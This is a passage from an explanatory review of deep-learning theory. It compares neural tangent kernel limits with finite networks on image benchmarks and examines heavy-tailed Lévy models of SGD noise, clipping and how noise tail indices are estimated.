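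The difference comes from how much each unit has to contribute. With the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, as in the previous section, each unit needs to change by only $6/\sqrt{m}$. With the factor $1/m$, the changes in the $m$ units have to add up to $6m$, so each unit has to change by 6 however many units there are. The smaller factor also means that a network with random starting weights has an output of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. It makes the gradients smaller too, so the learning rate has to increase in proportion to $m$ to keep training at the same speed.

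In 2018, several groups studied the $1/m$ limit for networks with one hidden layer, under the name "mean-field". Geiger and colleagues, and separately Yang and Hu in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), extended it to networks of any depth. Yang and Hu took the limit of the entire training procedure, whereas earlier work with the same tools had mostly taken the limit of the network at its random initialisation. Their scaling rules, called the maximal update parametrisation, are now used in practice. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features, and the frozen kernel results from one particular way of scaling the output.

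### Kernels against networks on images

Experiments are needed to determine which limit is closer to networks of ordinary size. The best-known comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and used small images.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute the lazy limit exactly for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They compared the resulting kernels with real networks of 1,024 channels per layer on the full CIFAR-10 data set of images in ten classes. The kernels and the networks both used squared error, and the networks were trained without common aids such as data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). Some of the networks ended with pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image. The table gives the percentage of test images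 that each model classified correctly.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel result, 77.43%, was about ten points above the previous record for a kernel that does not adapt to the data, and within six points of the matching network. The kernels were more accurate than the shallowest networks. But without pooling, going from 6 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by 11 points and slightly lowered the kernel's. The fixed kernel therefore does not capture most of the benefit of depth.

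This kind of comparison does not show which part of ordinary training produces the gap. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) started with networks trained at a small constant learning rate, where the theory should apply best, and then added the usual features of practical training. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels.

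In the base case, the kernels were more accurate than the fully connected networks and the convolutional networks without pooling, but less accurate than the convolutional networks with pooling. Averaging the predictions of many fully connected networks with different starting weights made them as accurate as the kernel. Their deficit therefore came mostly from random variation between starts, which the kernel's mean prediction does not have. Averaging does not explain the advantage of the convolutional networks with pooling, whose averaged predictions were much more accurate than those of the best kernels.

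Ordinary training practices moved the networks further from the theory and usually made them more accurate. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, added one or two points of accuracy for every architecture. A penalty in kernel regression pulls the weights towards their starting values instead, so it leads to a different solution. A larger learning rate added one or two points for the fully connected networks and those with pooling. For convolutional networks without pooling, adding early stopping to weight decay raised accuracy by a further 10 to 15 points, enough to beat the kernel.

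Comparing models' accuracy at a single data set size can mislead, because their ranking can flip as the data set grows. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore compares how fast test error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. For many models it falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. The main task was to tell dogs from horses in computer-generated images resembling CIFAR-10. The paper compares its main network, a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, with that network's empirical NTK (the kernel of the finite network) at the start of training and with its infinite-width kernel. All three used the same training settings, so they would become identical at infinite width.

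| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |

The network's exponent stayed above the kernel's when Vyas and colleagues changed the width to 16 or 1,024 channels, cut the learning rate tenfold, trained on the whole data set at every step, or dropped early stopping. The gap therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular choice of these settings, at least for this kind of task. Their appendix has the same comparison on a second data set, of house-number images.

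They also widened the network while keeping the training set at 4,000 images. The test error fell at first, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was larger with 1,000 house-number images and up to 4,096 channels. Simon and colleagues describe a common belief among theorists that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, so that finite size saves computation but usually makes predictions worse. The results of Vyas and colleagues count against this belief if the infinite network is the lazy one, but they don't cover the $1/m$ limit.

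### How the kernel changes during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the empirical NTK of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, over 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They measured the distance between the kernels at two moments as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores changes in overall size. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs. After that it kept changing at a slow, roughly constant speed, even in a run where the learning rate never dropped.

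To measure how useful the kernel was at each stage, they trained the network normally for some number of epochs, froze its slopes, and continued training with the tangent approximation at that point. Freezing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from freezing at the start, and freezing after 30 to 90 epochs roughly matched full training. The kernel therefore gained most of its usefulness in the first half of training, and a large part of it in the first 2%.

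The theory assumes a very wide network and a very small learning rate, so its failure could come from violating either assumption. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, Fort and colleagues continued ordinary training at a very low rate and compared it with the tangent approximation from the same point. Ordinary training still did better from starting points in the first few epochs, so finite width is enough to break the frozen-kernel description in this period. The gap disappeared for later starting points, so the kernel the network has learned by then describes slow training from that point on.

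The first few epochs also determine which low-loss region training ends in. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made at the very beginning ended in separate low-loss regions, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them, while copies made after two or three epochs ended in the same region. The choice of random batches could therefore change the final region only while the kernel was still changing quickly.

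Vyas and colleagues dispute that the change really slows down. They extracted the kernel at many points in training, fitted each one to the whole training set, and plotted its test error against training time on logarithmic axes. The error fell along a nearly straight line until the network fitted over 95% of its training data, after 32 epochs. A straight line on such a plot means that each doubling of the training time cuts the error by the same proportion. The improvement per epoch is therefore large early on and small later, which is compatible with the finding of a slowdown, but there is no natural moment after which the kernel stops improving.

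Training on more data also improves the network's kernel. If we train a network on $n$ examples and fit its final kernel to the same examples, the kernel predicts about as well as the network. In this sense the change in the kernel accounts for the network's entire advantage. But a kernel learned from a fixed number of examples falls behind as the data set grows. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images and fitted them to data sets of different sizes, and the exponents were only about 0.10.

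For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the 64-channel network and its starting kernel had almost the same test error. Some early agreement is expected because any smooth function is close to its tangent near the starting point. How long it lasts depends on how fast the weights move. Here it ended within the two or three epochs that Fort and colleagues call chaotic, and a plot with one point per epoch would not show it.

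More recent measurements cover newer architectures but few inputs. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) includes a vision transformer and a small language model, but it used only about 2,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10 because of limited GPU memory. Each output's gradient has one entry per weight, so storing the gradients of a billion-weight network for 2,000 examples would take two trillion numbers, even with one output per example.

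*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel values for ten training inputs over an 800-epoch run of a vision transformer. The difference between the kernel and a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero. The ten-by-ten grid of values looked the same from epoch 219 to the end. This agrees with the early change that Fort and colleagues found. However, ten inputs are very few, and plots on ordinary axes could hide the kind of slow improvement that Vyas and colleagues measured. The result is evidence that the kernel settles during training, not that it stays at its starting value.

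If the kernel settles at something useful, theorists can try to build on the trained kernel instead of the starting one. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, do this for networks trained on squared error with weight decay. Their central quantity is an effective dimension, which for a fixed kernel is

$$\sum_j \left(\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda}\right)^2,$$

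where the $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. An eigenvalue much larger than $\lambda$ adds about 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. The sum is therefore roughly the number of patterns that the model can fit freely, including patterns of noise.

Kharel and colleagues correct the effective dimension of a trained network for the curvature of its outputs. They prove that, if the noise in the answers is well-behaved and the training error stays bounded, the expected gap between the error on training answers and on fresh answers to the same inputs is at most of order $\sqrt{D/n}$, where $D$ is the expected effective dimension. In their experiments, the fixed-kernel version of this dimension was much lower after training than before, so training had concentrated the kernel on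 fewer patterns. The theorem applies to the minimum where training ends and does not describe how training gets there.

### Corrections for finite width and depth

Another approach keeps the starting kernel and adds corrections. The kernel depends on the weights, so it has a rate of change, which we can write in the same form as the equation for the outputs:

$$\frac{d K(x, x')}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_3(x, x', x_j)\, r_j.$$

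The function $K_3$ of three inputs measures how much a correction on one example changes the kernel between the other two. $K_3$ itself changes at a rate given by a function $K_4$ of four inputs, and so on. Huang and Yau (2019) derived this infinite chain of equations, which is exact for networks with smooth activation functions, in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*.

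In the two-weight network, $K_3 = 4ab = 4f$. The relative change in the kernel per unit change in the output is $K_3$ divided by the square of the kernel. At the start, this is $4f/(2f)^2 = 1/f$, which gives the earlier 1% change at an output of 100 and the 100-fold change at an output of 0.01.

Huang and Yau proved that the kernel of a wide network changes at a rate of order $1/m$, apart from logarithmic factors and growth with time. This confirmed the rate Lee and colleagues measured in 2019. They also showed that we can cut off the chain of equations by assuming that the function of $p$ inputs stays constant. This leaves a finite set of equations whose error over a limited training time shrinks as $m^{-p/2}$. Unlike the frozen kernel, the kernel in these equations adapts to the data.

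The corrections assume that the network is already close to the lazy regime, so they work best when a fixed kernel is already a good approximation. Huang and Yau need the width to be at least of order $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, to guarantee that training reaches zero error, but the width of practical networks is usually much smaller than $n$. Vyas and colleagues found that adding higher-order terms, fixed at their starting values, could not reproduce their network's performance, and that these terms changed significantly during training.

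A network with many units in each layer can still be far from the theory if it is also very deep. In a ReLU network with the usual random start, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of $5/m$. After $L$ layers, the product of these factors has a variance of $(1 + 5/m)^L - 1$. With 10 layers of 1,000 units this is 0.05, so the squared length is nearly the same for every random start. With 100 layers of 100 units it is about 130, so the squared length depends almost entirely on the starting weights. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) describes results by Hanin and Nica and by Seleznova and Kutyniok that show the same effect in the kernel, whose variance becomes much larger than its mean when the ratio of depth to width is large.

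Making the network infinitely wide first and then deeper avoids the randomness, but *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) shows that the limit is trivial and cannot explain how well deep networks perform. The kernel no longer distinguishes between new inputs, so the predictions for them don't depend on the data. St-Arnaud and colleagues proved that the predictions stay useful if the depth increases slowly enough with the size of the data set and training stops at a suitable time. They also note that practical networks usually have a small ratio of depth to width.

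### What a fixed kernel still explains

St-Arnaud and colleagues also question the claim that lazy networks have no features. Yang and Hu trained networks to predict words from their neighbours and used the hidden layer as a description of each word. On word analogies, the descriptions from the lazy limit scored close to zero, while those from the feature-learning limit did much better. St-Arnaud and colleagues object that these networks had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function, so each word started with a random description unrelated to any other. With two hidden layers and ReLU units, the starting descriptions of different words are already correlated.

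They also argue for measuring the hidden layer's movement as a whole. In their two-layer ReLU network, the activations of the last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.90 at width 10,000 and 10.56 at width 30,000. They prove that the inner product between the hidden activations for two inputs changes during training, even in the infinite-width limit.

The network of paired units supports this argument only in part. At a width of 10,000, its hidden activations move a total distance of 3.0, and this hardly changes as the width grows. The movement matters because it contributes half of the change in the output. But the vector of starting activations has a length of $\sqrt{m}$, which is 100 at this width and 1,000 at a width of a million. The movement therefore shrinks from 3% to 0.3% of the starting length, and the geometry of the representation becomes fixed. An inner product can likewise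 change by a fixed amount while its starting value grows in proportion to the width. The measurements are also hard to interpret as evidence about the lazy limit, because the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138 between the two widths, whereas the theory predicts a fall.

The stronger defence is that fixed kernels make correct predictions. Given the kernel and the structure of the data, theorists can calculate a linearised network's average test error for any target function. Simon and colleagues list several effects of real training that linearised models reproduce, including a preference for simple functions and double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. In linearised models, test error also falls as a power law in the amount of data, though the exponents Vyas and colleagues measured show that the predicted rate can be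 wrong.

A fixed kernel can also predict how a change in architecture affects accuracy. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, adding pooling to an 11-layer model raised the kernel's accuracy by 11.5 points and the network's by 13.4, so the kernel captures most of the benefit of pooling before the network has seen any data. A fixed kernel may also suit training that begins from good weights, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear.

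## What would heavy-tailed noise do to the path?

The Brownian model of gradient noise assumes finite variance, and Şimşekli and colleagues asked what would follow if the variance were infinite. Mathematicians had already worked out how a particle moves through a landscape of valleys under such noise, and Şimşekli and colleagues applied their theorems to SGD. The argument depends on treating the variance as infinite, but the variance of real gradient noise is always finite, because at any given weights a finite training set has a largest possible gradient error. Infinite variance can only approximate noise whose rare values are very large, and researchers dispute how good the approximation is.

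### Sums that do not become Gaussian

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Here the tail is usually a power law, in which the probability of a value larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is called the tail index, and a smaller index makes extreme values more likely. If $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance is infinite. The variance of a sample then does not converge as the sample grows, because occasionally a new value outweighs all the earlier ones.

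The sum of $n$ independent draws with mean zero and finite variance grows like $\sqrt{n}$, and its shape approaches a Gaussian. The generalised central limit theorem covers draws with a tail index below 2. Their sum grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$, and its shape approaches an alpha-stable distribution. Şimşekli and colleagues use the symmetric members of this family. Most of them have no simple formula for their density, so the definition uses the average of $e^{i\omega X}$ over the random value $X$:

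$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{i\omega X}\right] = e^{-|\sigma\omega|^{\alpha}}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the spread, and $\alpha = 2$ gives a Gaussian with variance $2\sigma^2$. Adding $n$ independent copies of $X$ multiplies the averages, which gives $e^{-n|\sigma\omega|^\alpha}$. This is the same formula with $n^{1/\alpha}\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$, so the sum has the same shape as a single draw but is $n^{1/\alpha}$ times as wide. The name "stable" refers to this property.

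The tail index strongly affects how often extreme values occur. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, about one draw in 75 lies beyond $\pm 10$, compared with about one in 650 billion for the Gaussian with the same scale.

Heavy tails also make averaging over a batch less effective. The sum of the errors from $S$ examples is $S^{1/\alpha}$ times as wide as the error from one example, so their average is $S^{1/\alpha - 1}$ times as wide. Halving the noise requires a batch 4 times as large if the noise is Gaussian, 8 times as large at $\alpha = 1.5$, and 2,048 times as large at $\alpha = 1.1$.

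### An equation with jumps

If the noise in each weight is alpha-stable with scale $\sigma$, the total that SGD adds over the $1/\eta$ steps in a unit of time has the scale

$$\varepsilon = \eta\,\sigma \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\right)^{1/\alpha} = \eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,\sigma.$$

For $\alpha = 2$ this is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, as in the Gaussian SDE. Şimşekli and colleagues therefore model SGD by

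$$d\theta_t = -\nabla L(\theta_t)\,dt + \varepsilon\, dZ_t,$$

where $Z_t$ is an alpha-stable Lévy process instead of Brownian motion. Like Brownian motion, it starts at zero, and its changes over separate stretches of time are independent. Its change over a time $s$ is alpha-stable with scale $s^{1/\alpha}$. Unlike Brownian motion, it can jump from one value to another without passing through the values in between. In SGD, a jump corresponds to a single step in which the batch gradient is wildly wrong.

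### Climbing the wall or jumping over it

Suppose the loss depends on one weight and has a valley whose walls peak at height $H$, a distance $a$ on each side of the lowest point. How long does the noise take to push the weight out of the valley?

A Brownian path has to pass through every height as it climbs, while the drift keeps pushing it back down. If the weight stayed in the valley for a very long time, its probability of being near a point at height $h$ would be proportional to $e^{-2h/\varepsilon^2}$. It therefore spends a fraction of order $e^{-2H/\varepsilon^2}$ of its time near the top of the wall, at height $H$, so the time to escape is of order $e^{2H/\varepsilon^2}$. The valley's width changes this time only by a multiplying factor.

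A Lévy path can escape in one jump. Jumps longer than $a$ arrive at a rate of $(2/\alpha)(\varepsilon/a)^\alpha$, and between them the drift returns the weight to the bottom, so small movements do not add up. The escape time is the average wait for a jump that is long enough, as Imkeller and Pavlyukevich proved in 2006 for the limit of small noise. Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019), in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, an extended version of the original paper, give the two results as

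$$T_{\text{Brownian}} \sim e^{2H/\varepsilon^2}, \qquad T_{\text{Lévy}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With a noise level of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the formulas give the following times. The Brownian column includes only the exponential factor.

| Wall height $H$ | Distance to the wall $a$ | Brownian time | Lévy time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 22,000 | 24 |
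| 0.1 | 1 | 490 million | 24 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 22,000 | 67 |

Doubling the height multiplies the Brownian time by about 22,000 and leaves the Lévy time unchanged. Doubling the width multiplies the Lévy time by 2.8. At this tail index, a noise level of 0.1 corresponds to $\eta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 1$, so a time of 24 is about 24,000 steps of SGD.

These numbers depend on how the noise is scaled, and the paper mixes conventions. The exponent $2H/\varepsilon^2$ is for standard Brownian motion, but the paper's alpha-stable process becomes $\sqrt{2}$ times standard Brownian motion at $\alpha = 2$. On that scale the exponent is $H/\varepsilon^2$, and doubling the height multiplies the time by 148. The factor $\alpha/2$ in the Lévy formula is for a process that makes large jumps more often than the one the paper defines. With the paper's definition, the time of 24 would be about 79. The Lévy time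 still grows as a power of the width and does not depend on the height.

Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in slides titled *Eliminating Sharp Minima with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*, contrast conspiracy with catastrophe. Light-tailed noise causes a rare event only when everything goes wrong together, such as thousands of small pushes all pointing uphill, whereas a few huge pushes are enough when the noise is heavy-tailed.

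Şimşekli and colleagues used this contrast to argue against the Gaussian model. Small-batch SGD seems to find wide minima in a realistic number of steps. Brownian noise of constant strength would keep the weights in deep valleys, whether wide or narrow, and the time the weights need to reach their long-run distribution often grows exponentially with their number. With Lévy noise, the weights can escape a valley quickly, and how quickly depends on its width.

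This is weaker evidence against Gaussian noise than it looks, because the strength of gradient noise changes as the weights move. Suppose a flat valley and a sharp valley both have walls of height 0.1, and the noise variance $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01 in the flat valley and 0.02 in the sharp one. The exponents are 20 and 10, so Brownian noise pushes the weight out of the sharp valley about 22,000 times as fast. Şimşekli and colleagues argue that their criticism applies to Gaussian noise with any covariance, but in this example Gaussian noise keeps the weight in the flat valley far longer than in the sharp one, without any jumps.

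### Time spent in a wide valley and a narrow one

The Lévy model also predicts how the weight divides its time between valleys. Suppose that there are two minima, at $-1$ and $3$, with the top of the barrier between them at 0. To leave the narrow valley, the weight has to jump more than 1 to the right. To leave the wide valley, it has to jump more than 3 to the left. Jumps longer than $a$ in one direction arrive at a rate of $(1/\alpha)(\varepsilon/a)^\alpha$. In the long run there are as many moves one way as the other, so the share of time in each valley is inversely proportional to the rate of leaving it. For minima at distances $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the barrier, the shares of time $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ satisfy

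$$\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} = \left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The time spent in a valley is therefore proportional to its width, measured from the minimum to the barrier, raised to the power $\alpha$, and does not depend on its depth.

Şimşekli and colleagues also wrote, informally, that a smaller $\alpha$ increases the probability of jumping into a wide basin. But the formula implies that, in the long run, the preference for the wide valley grows with $\alpha$ for $\alpha$ below 2. The table shows this for the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The last column gives the probability that a weight starting in the narrow valley is in the wide one after 50 units of time.

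| Tail index | Average stay in the narrow valley | Average stay in the wide valley | Long-run share in the wide valley | In the wide valley at time 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 | 71 | 79% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 47 | 246 | 84% | 60% |
| 1.9 | 151 | 1,217 | 89% | 28% |

With heavier tails, the weight reaches the wide valley sooner but also leaves it sooner. The informal claim can therefore be right for a short training run and wrong for a long one. At exactly $\alpha = 2$, the jumps disappear and the wall heights determine the escape times again.

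### From one weight to a network

These formulas apply in the limit of small noise and assume separate valleys, each with a single lowest point where the curvature is positive. The one-unit network from the first section violates this assumption because its minima form a curve, $aw = 6$, along which the loss is flat. Şimşekli and colleagues list such flat directions as an open problem for the theory. It is also unclear whether the loss surfaces of large networks have separate valleys.

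The model also gives every weight its own independent Lévy process. Independent Lévy processes almost never jump at the same moment, so each jump changes a single weight, whereas one bad batch in a real network can shift many weights together. The escape time therefore depends on the valley's orientation relative to the weight axes. If a valley's narrow direction is an equal mixture of a million weights, then at $\alpha = 1.5$ the escape is about 32 times as fast as from a valley of the same shape whose narrow direction is a single weight. Under Brownian noise of equal strength in every weight, the escape time does not depend on orientation.

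Another simplification is that all the weights have the same tail index. Şimşekli and colleagues cite a theorem for noise with several tail indices, which shows that the smallest index determines the escape time if the noise is weak enough. In *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Battash and Lindenbaum (2023) gave each weight its own index and proved that training is most likely to leave a valley along the weights with the heaviest tails. For example, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a distance of 1, a weight with an index of 1.2 makes a jump long enough to escape about 24 times as often as one with an index of 1.8. But the number of weights also matters. At this noise level, a thousand weights with an index of 1.8 would together cause more escapes than ten with an index of 1.2.

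Battash and Lindenbaum also let the noise shrink as the learning rate falls during training, which makes large jumps rarer and smaller. They argue that lowering the learning rate helps by weakening the noise as well as by shortening the steps.

Like the Gaussian SDE, the Lévy equation has been proven to match SGD only at small learning rates. *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2019) derives how small the learning rate has to be. It uses noise with a Gaussian part and an alpha-stable part, and compares when the equation and SGD first leave a ball around a minimum. If the learning rate is small enough, the probability of still being inside the ball after a given time is nearly the same for both, apart from a slight change in the ball's radius.

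The proof relies on the Gaussian part of the noise and requires a tail index above 1. It also requires the gradient to grow more slowly than linearly with distance from the minimum, so a quadratic loss satisfies the conditions only locally. One condition makes the maximum learning rate inversely proportional to the square of the number of weights. For a million weights, the limit is $10^{12}$ times lower than for one, all else being equal, so the guarantee is of no use for networks of practical size. The equation may still be a good approximation at much higher learning rates.

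Nguyen and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits to at least 90% accuracy. They then continued training with batches of 10, without adding noise, and measured how long the weights took to move a distance of 1. The error in this time grew with the learning rate, and it grew faster for wider and deeper networks. This agrees with the theory's prediction that larger networks need lower learning rates. The experiment is only indirect evidence about valleys, because weights can move a distance of 1 without leaving a valley.

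### Clipping turns one jump into several

Many training programs clip their gradients, which means that they shorten any update longer than a threshold $b$. One jump is then not enough to leave a valley whose nearest edge is further than $b$ from the minimum. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021) show in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* that the weight needs at least $J$ jumps to get out, where $J$ is $r/b$ rounded up and $r$ is the distance from the minimum to the nearest edge.

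Without clipping, an escape needs one noise value of order $1/\eta$, because the learning rate multiplies the noise. The probability of such a value is of order $\eta^\alpha$, so the escape takes of order $\eta^{-\alpha}$ steps. With clipping, the drift pulls the weight back to the minimum within about $1/\eta$ steps of a jump, and the next large value has to arrive before then. The probability of this is of order $(1/\eta) \times \eta^{\alpha} = \eta^{\alpha-1}$. Each additional jump therefore multiplies the waiting time by $\eta^{-(\alpha-1)}$, which gives

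$$\text{steps to escape} \sim \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\right)^{1 + J(\alpha - 1)}.$$

Wang and colleagues checked the exponents by simulating training on a one-dimensional loss, using noise with a tail index of 1.2. They started the weight in a valley whose nearest edge was 0.64 from the minimum. Without clipping, the weight needed one jump to escape. It needed two with a clipping threshold of 0.5 and three with a threshold of 0.28. The predicted exponents for these cases are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and the average escape times over 20 runs fitted them well. With these exponents, cutting the learning rate tenfold multiplies the escape times by about 16, 25 and 40.

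Clipping hardly affects escapes from narrow valleys, which still take one jump, but it greatly slows escapes from wide ones. As the learning rate goes to zero, so does the share of time spent in valleys that take fewer than the maximum number of jumps to escape. In the Lévy model without clipping, narrow valleys get a smaller share of the time, but that share does not vanish.

Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, simulated SGD on a loss with two narrow valleys, whose edges were 0.21 from their minima, and two wide ones, whose edges were 0.62 and 0.64 away. The ten runs of 10 million steps all started in a narrow valley and used a learning rate of 0.001. With heavy-tailed noise and no clipping, the weight visited all four valleys. With clipping at a threshold of 0.5, it spent almost all its time in the two wide ones. With Gaussian noise,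 it stayed in the narrow valley where it started, with or without clipping.

Wang and Rhee extended the theory to any number of weights and to noise whose strength changes with the weights. They proved that, for small learning rates and on a suitable time scale, the whole path behaves like a random process that jumps only between the widest minima. The noise can push the weights in any direction, and its coordinates need not be independent. The theorem assumes separate valleys, a single tail index above 1, and noise generated from a new independent random draw at each step.

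In this theory, a valley's width is the minimum number of jumps needed to leave it. With a clipping threshold of 0.5, valleys with edges at 0.51 and 0.99 count as equally wide because both take two jumps, while one with an edge at 0.49 counts as narrower because it takes one. If the threshold is larger than the distance to the edge of every valley, all of them take one jump and clipping eliminates none. Width in this sense differs from flatness, since a valley can have distant edges and a sharply curved bottom.

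The threshold also affects which valleys the weight can reach. Wang and Rhee give an example of three valleys in a row, where the middle one's edges are 0.6 and 0.9 from its minimum. With a threshold of 0.5, the weight can leave on either side in two jumps. With a threshold of 0.4, two jumps cover at most 0.8, so the weight nearly always leaves through the nearer edge. It can then leave the third valley but hardly ever re-enters it, and the result about the widest minima holds only within groups of valleys that the weight can move between.

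Training also has to last long enough for the preference for wide minima to appear, and Wang and Rhee note that this may take impractically long if the tails are not heavy enough. Ignoring constants, escaping a three-jump valley at a learning rate of 0.001 takes about 63,000 steps if the tail index is 1.2, 32 million if it is 1.5 and more than 100 billion if it is 1.9.

For this reason, and because Wang and colleagues' image tasks did not have heavy-tailed noise at the start of training, both papers add it artificially. The method estimates the gradient noise by comparing a small batch with a large one, multiplies it by a random number from a power law, and clips the resulting update. Wang and Rhee used this method to train an 11-layer convolutional network on house-number images. It classified 88.3% of test images correctly, compared with 85.9% for ordinary SGD and 86.0% for SGD with clipping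 alone. Adding the noise without clipping gave 30.5%, so the improvement required both.

The sharpness results were less consistent. Wang and Rhee measured sharpness as the average change in loss after small random changes to the weights. On house numbers, it fell from 0.041 with ordinary SGD to 0.002 with their method. On CIFAR-10, one of the method's two versions had a sharpness of 0.060, compared with 0.039 for ordinary SGD, though the margins of error overlap. They measured sharpness at the end of training, so the results do not establish whether the weights jumped between valleys during training.

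## Is the gradient noise in real training heavy-tailed?

The jump theory applies to real networks only if a few batches push the weights far more than the rest do. Şimşekli and colleagues reported in 2019 that ordinary image classifiers have gradient noise with a tail index close to 1. Over the next three years, other groups found noise that looked mostly Gaussian in similar networks. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as a sample.

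Suppose we fix the weights at some point in training and record the gradient noise for many batches in a table, with one row per weight and one column per batch. Each row shows how the noise in one weight's gradient varies from batch to batch, which is the variation that could make the weights jump. Each column shows the noise across all the weights for a single batch. If some weights have much noisier gradients than others in every batch, the columns look heavy-tailed even though no batch is unusual.

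### A tail index from pooled noise

Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every 100 steps they split the training set into batches, subtracted the full gradient from each batch gradient, and joined the resulting noise vectors end to end into one list. With a million weights and 100 batches of 500 images, the list has 100 million entries.

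Their estimator relies on how fast sums grow. A sum of 100 alpha-stable draws is 10 times as wide as one draw if the draws are Gaussian, 46 times if the tail index is 1.2 and 100 times if it is 1. The method cuts the list of $K$ entries into blocks of $K_1$ neighbours and adds up each block. If $A$ is the average logarithm of the size of a single entry, and $B$ is the same average for the block sums, the estimate is

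$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\log K_1}{B - A}.$$

Şimşekli and colleagues chose $K_1$ as close as possible to $\sqrt{K}$, which is 10,000 in the example. On artificial alpha-stable data, the estimator recovered the correct index over a wide range.

On CIFAR-10, the estimated tail index for fully connected networks was between 1.1 and 1.2 at every size. For AlexNet it settled between 1.0 and 1.1 once the network was wide enough to perform well. On handwritten digits, larger networks had a lower index. Batch size made almost no difference, although by the central limit theorem larger batches should bring the noise closer to Gaussian.

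In almost all of Şimşekli and colleagues' experiments, the estimate fell quickly at the start of training. In a network with nine layers of 512 units, it reached its minimum after about 1,000 steps, when the accuracy suddenly dropped and then recovered. They interpreted the drop as a jump, though they could not tell whether the weights had entered a different valley. Overshooting along a sharply curved direction, as in the narrow valley of the first section, could also cause such a drop.

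### What pooling does to Gaussian noise

Suppose the gradient noise on every weight is exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of the weights and 10 for the other 1%. Kurtosis, the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, is a common measure of tail weight and equals 3 for any Gaussian. If we pool the noise values from all the weights into one list, its kurtosis is about 76. About one value in 210 lies more than five of the list's standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian. A histogram of the list would look strongly heavy-tailed, even though the noise on each weight is Gaussian.

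Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, raised two objections to how Şimşekli and colleagues used the estimator. First, the estimator is guaranteed to work only on alpha-stable data. On other data it still returns a number, but that number may not describe the tail. Second, it assumes independent entries, but the noise in different weights of a large network is not independent.

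We can calculate how much these problems affect the estimate for Gaussian noise, whose correct index is 2. The table gives the estimate for blocks of 10,000 entries.

| Gaussian noise in the pooled list | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Independent entries of equal size | 2.00 |
| Independent, 1% of entries 10 times as large | 1.87 |
| Independent, 1% of entries 100 times as large | 1.34 |
| Equal size, correlation of 0.01 within each block | 1.33 |
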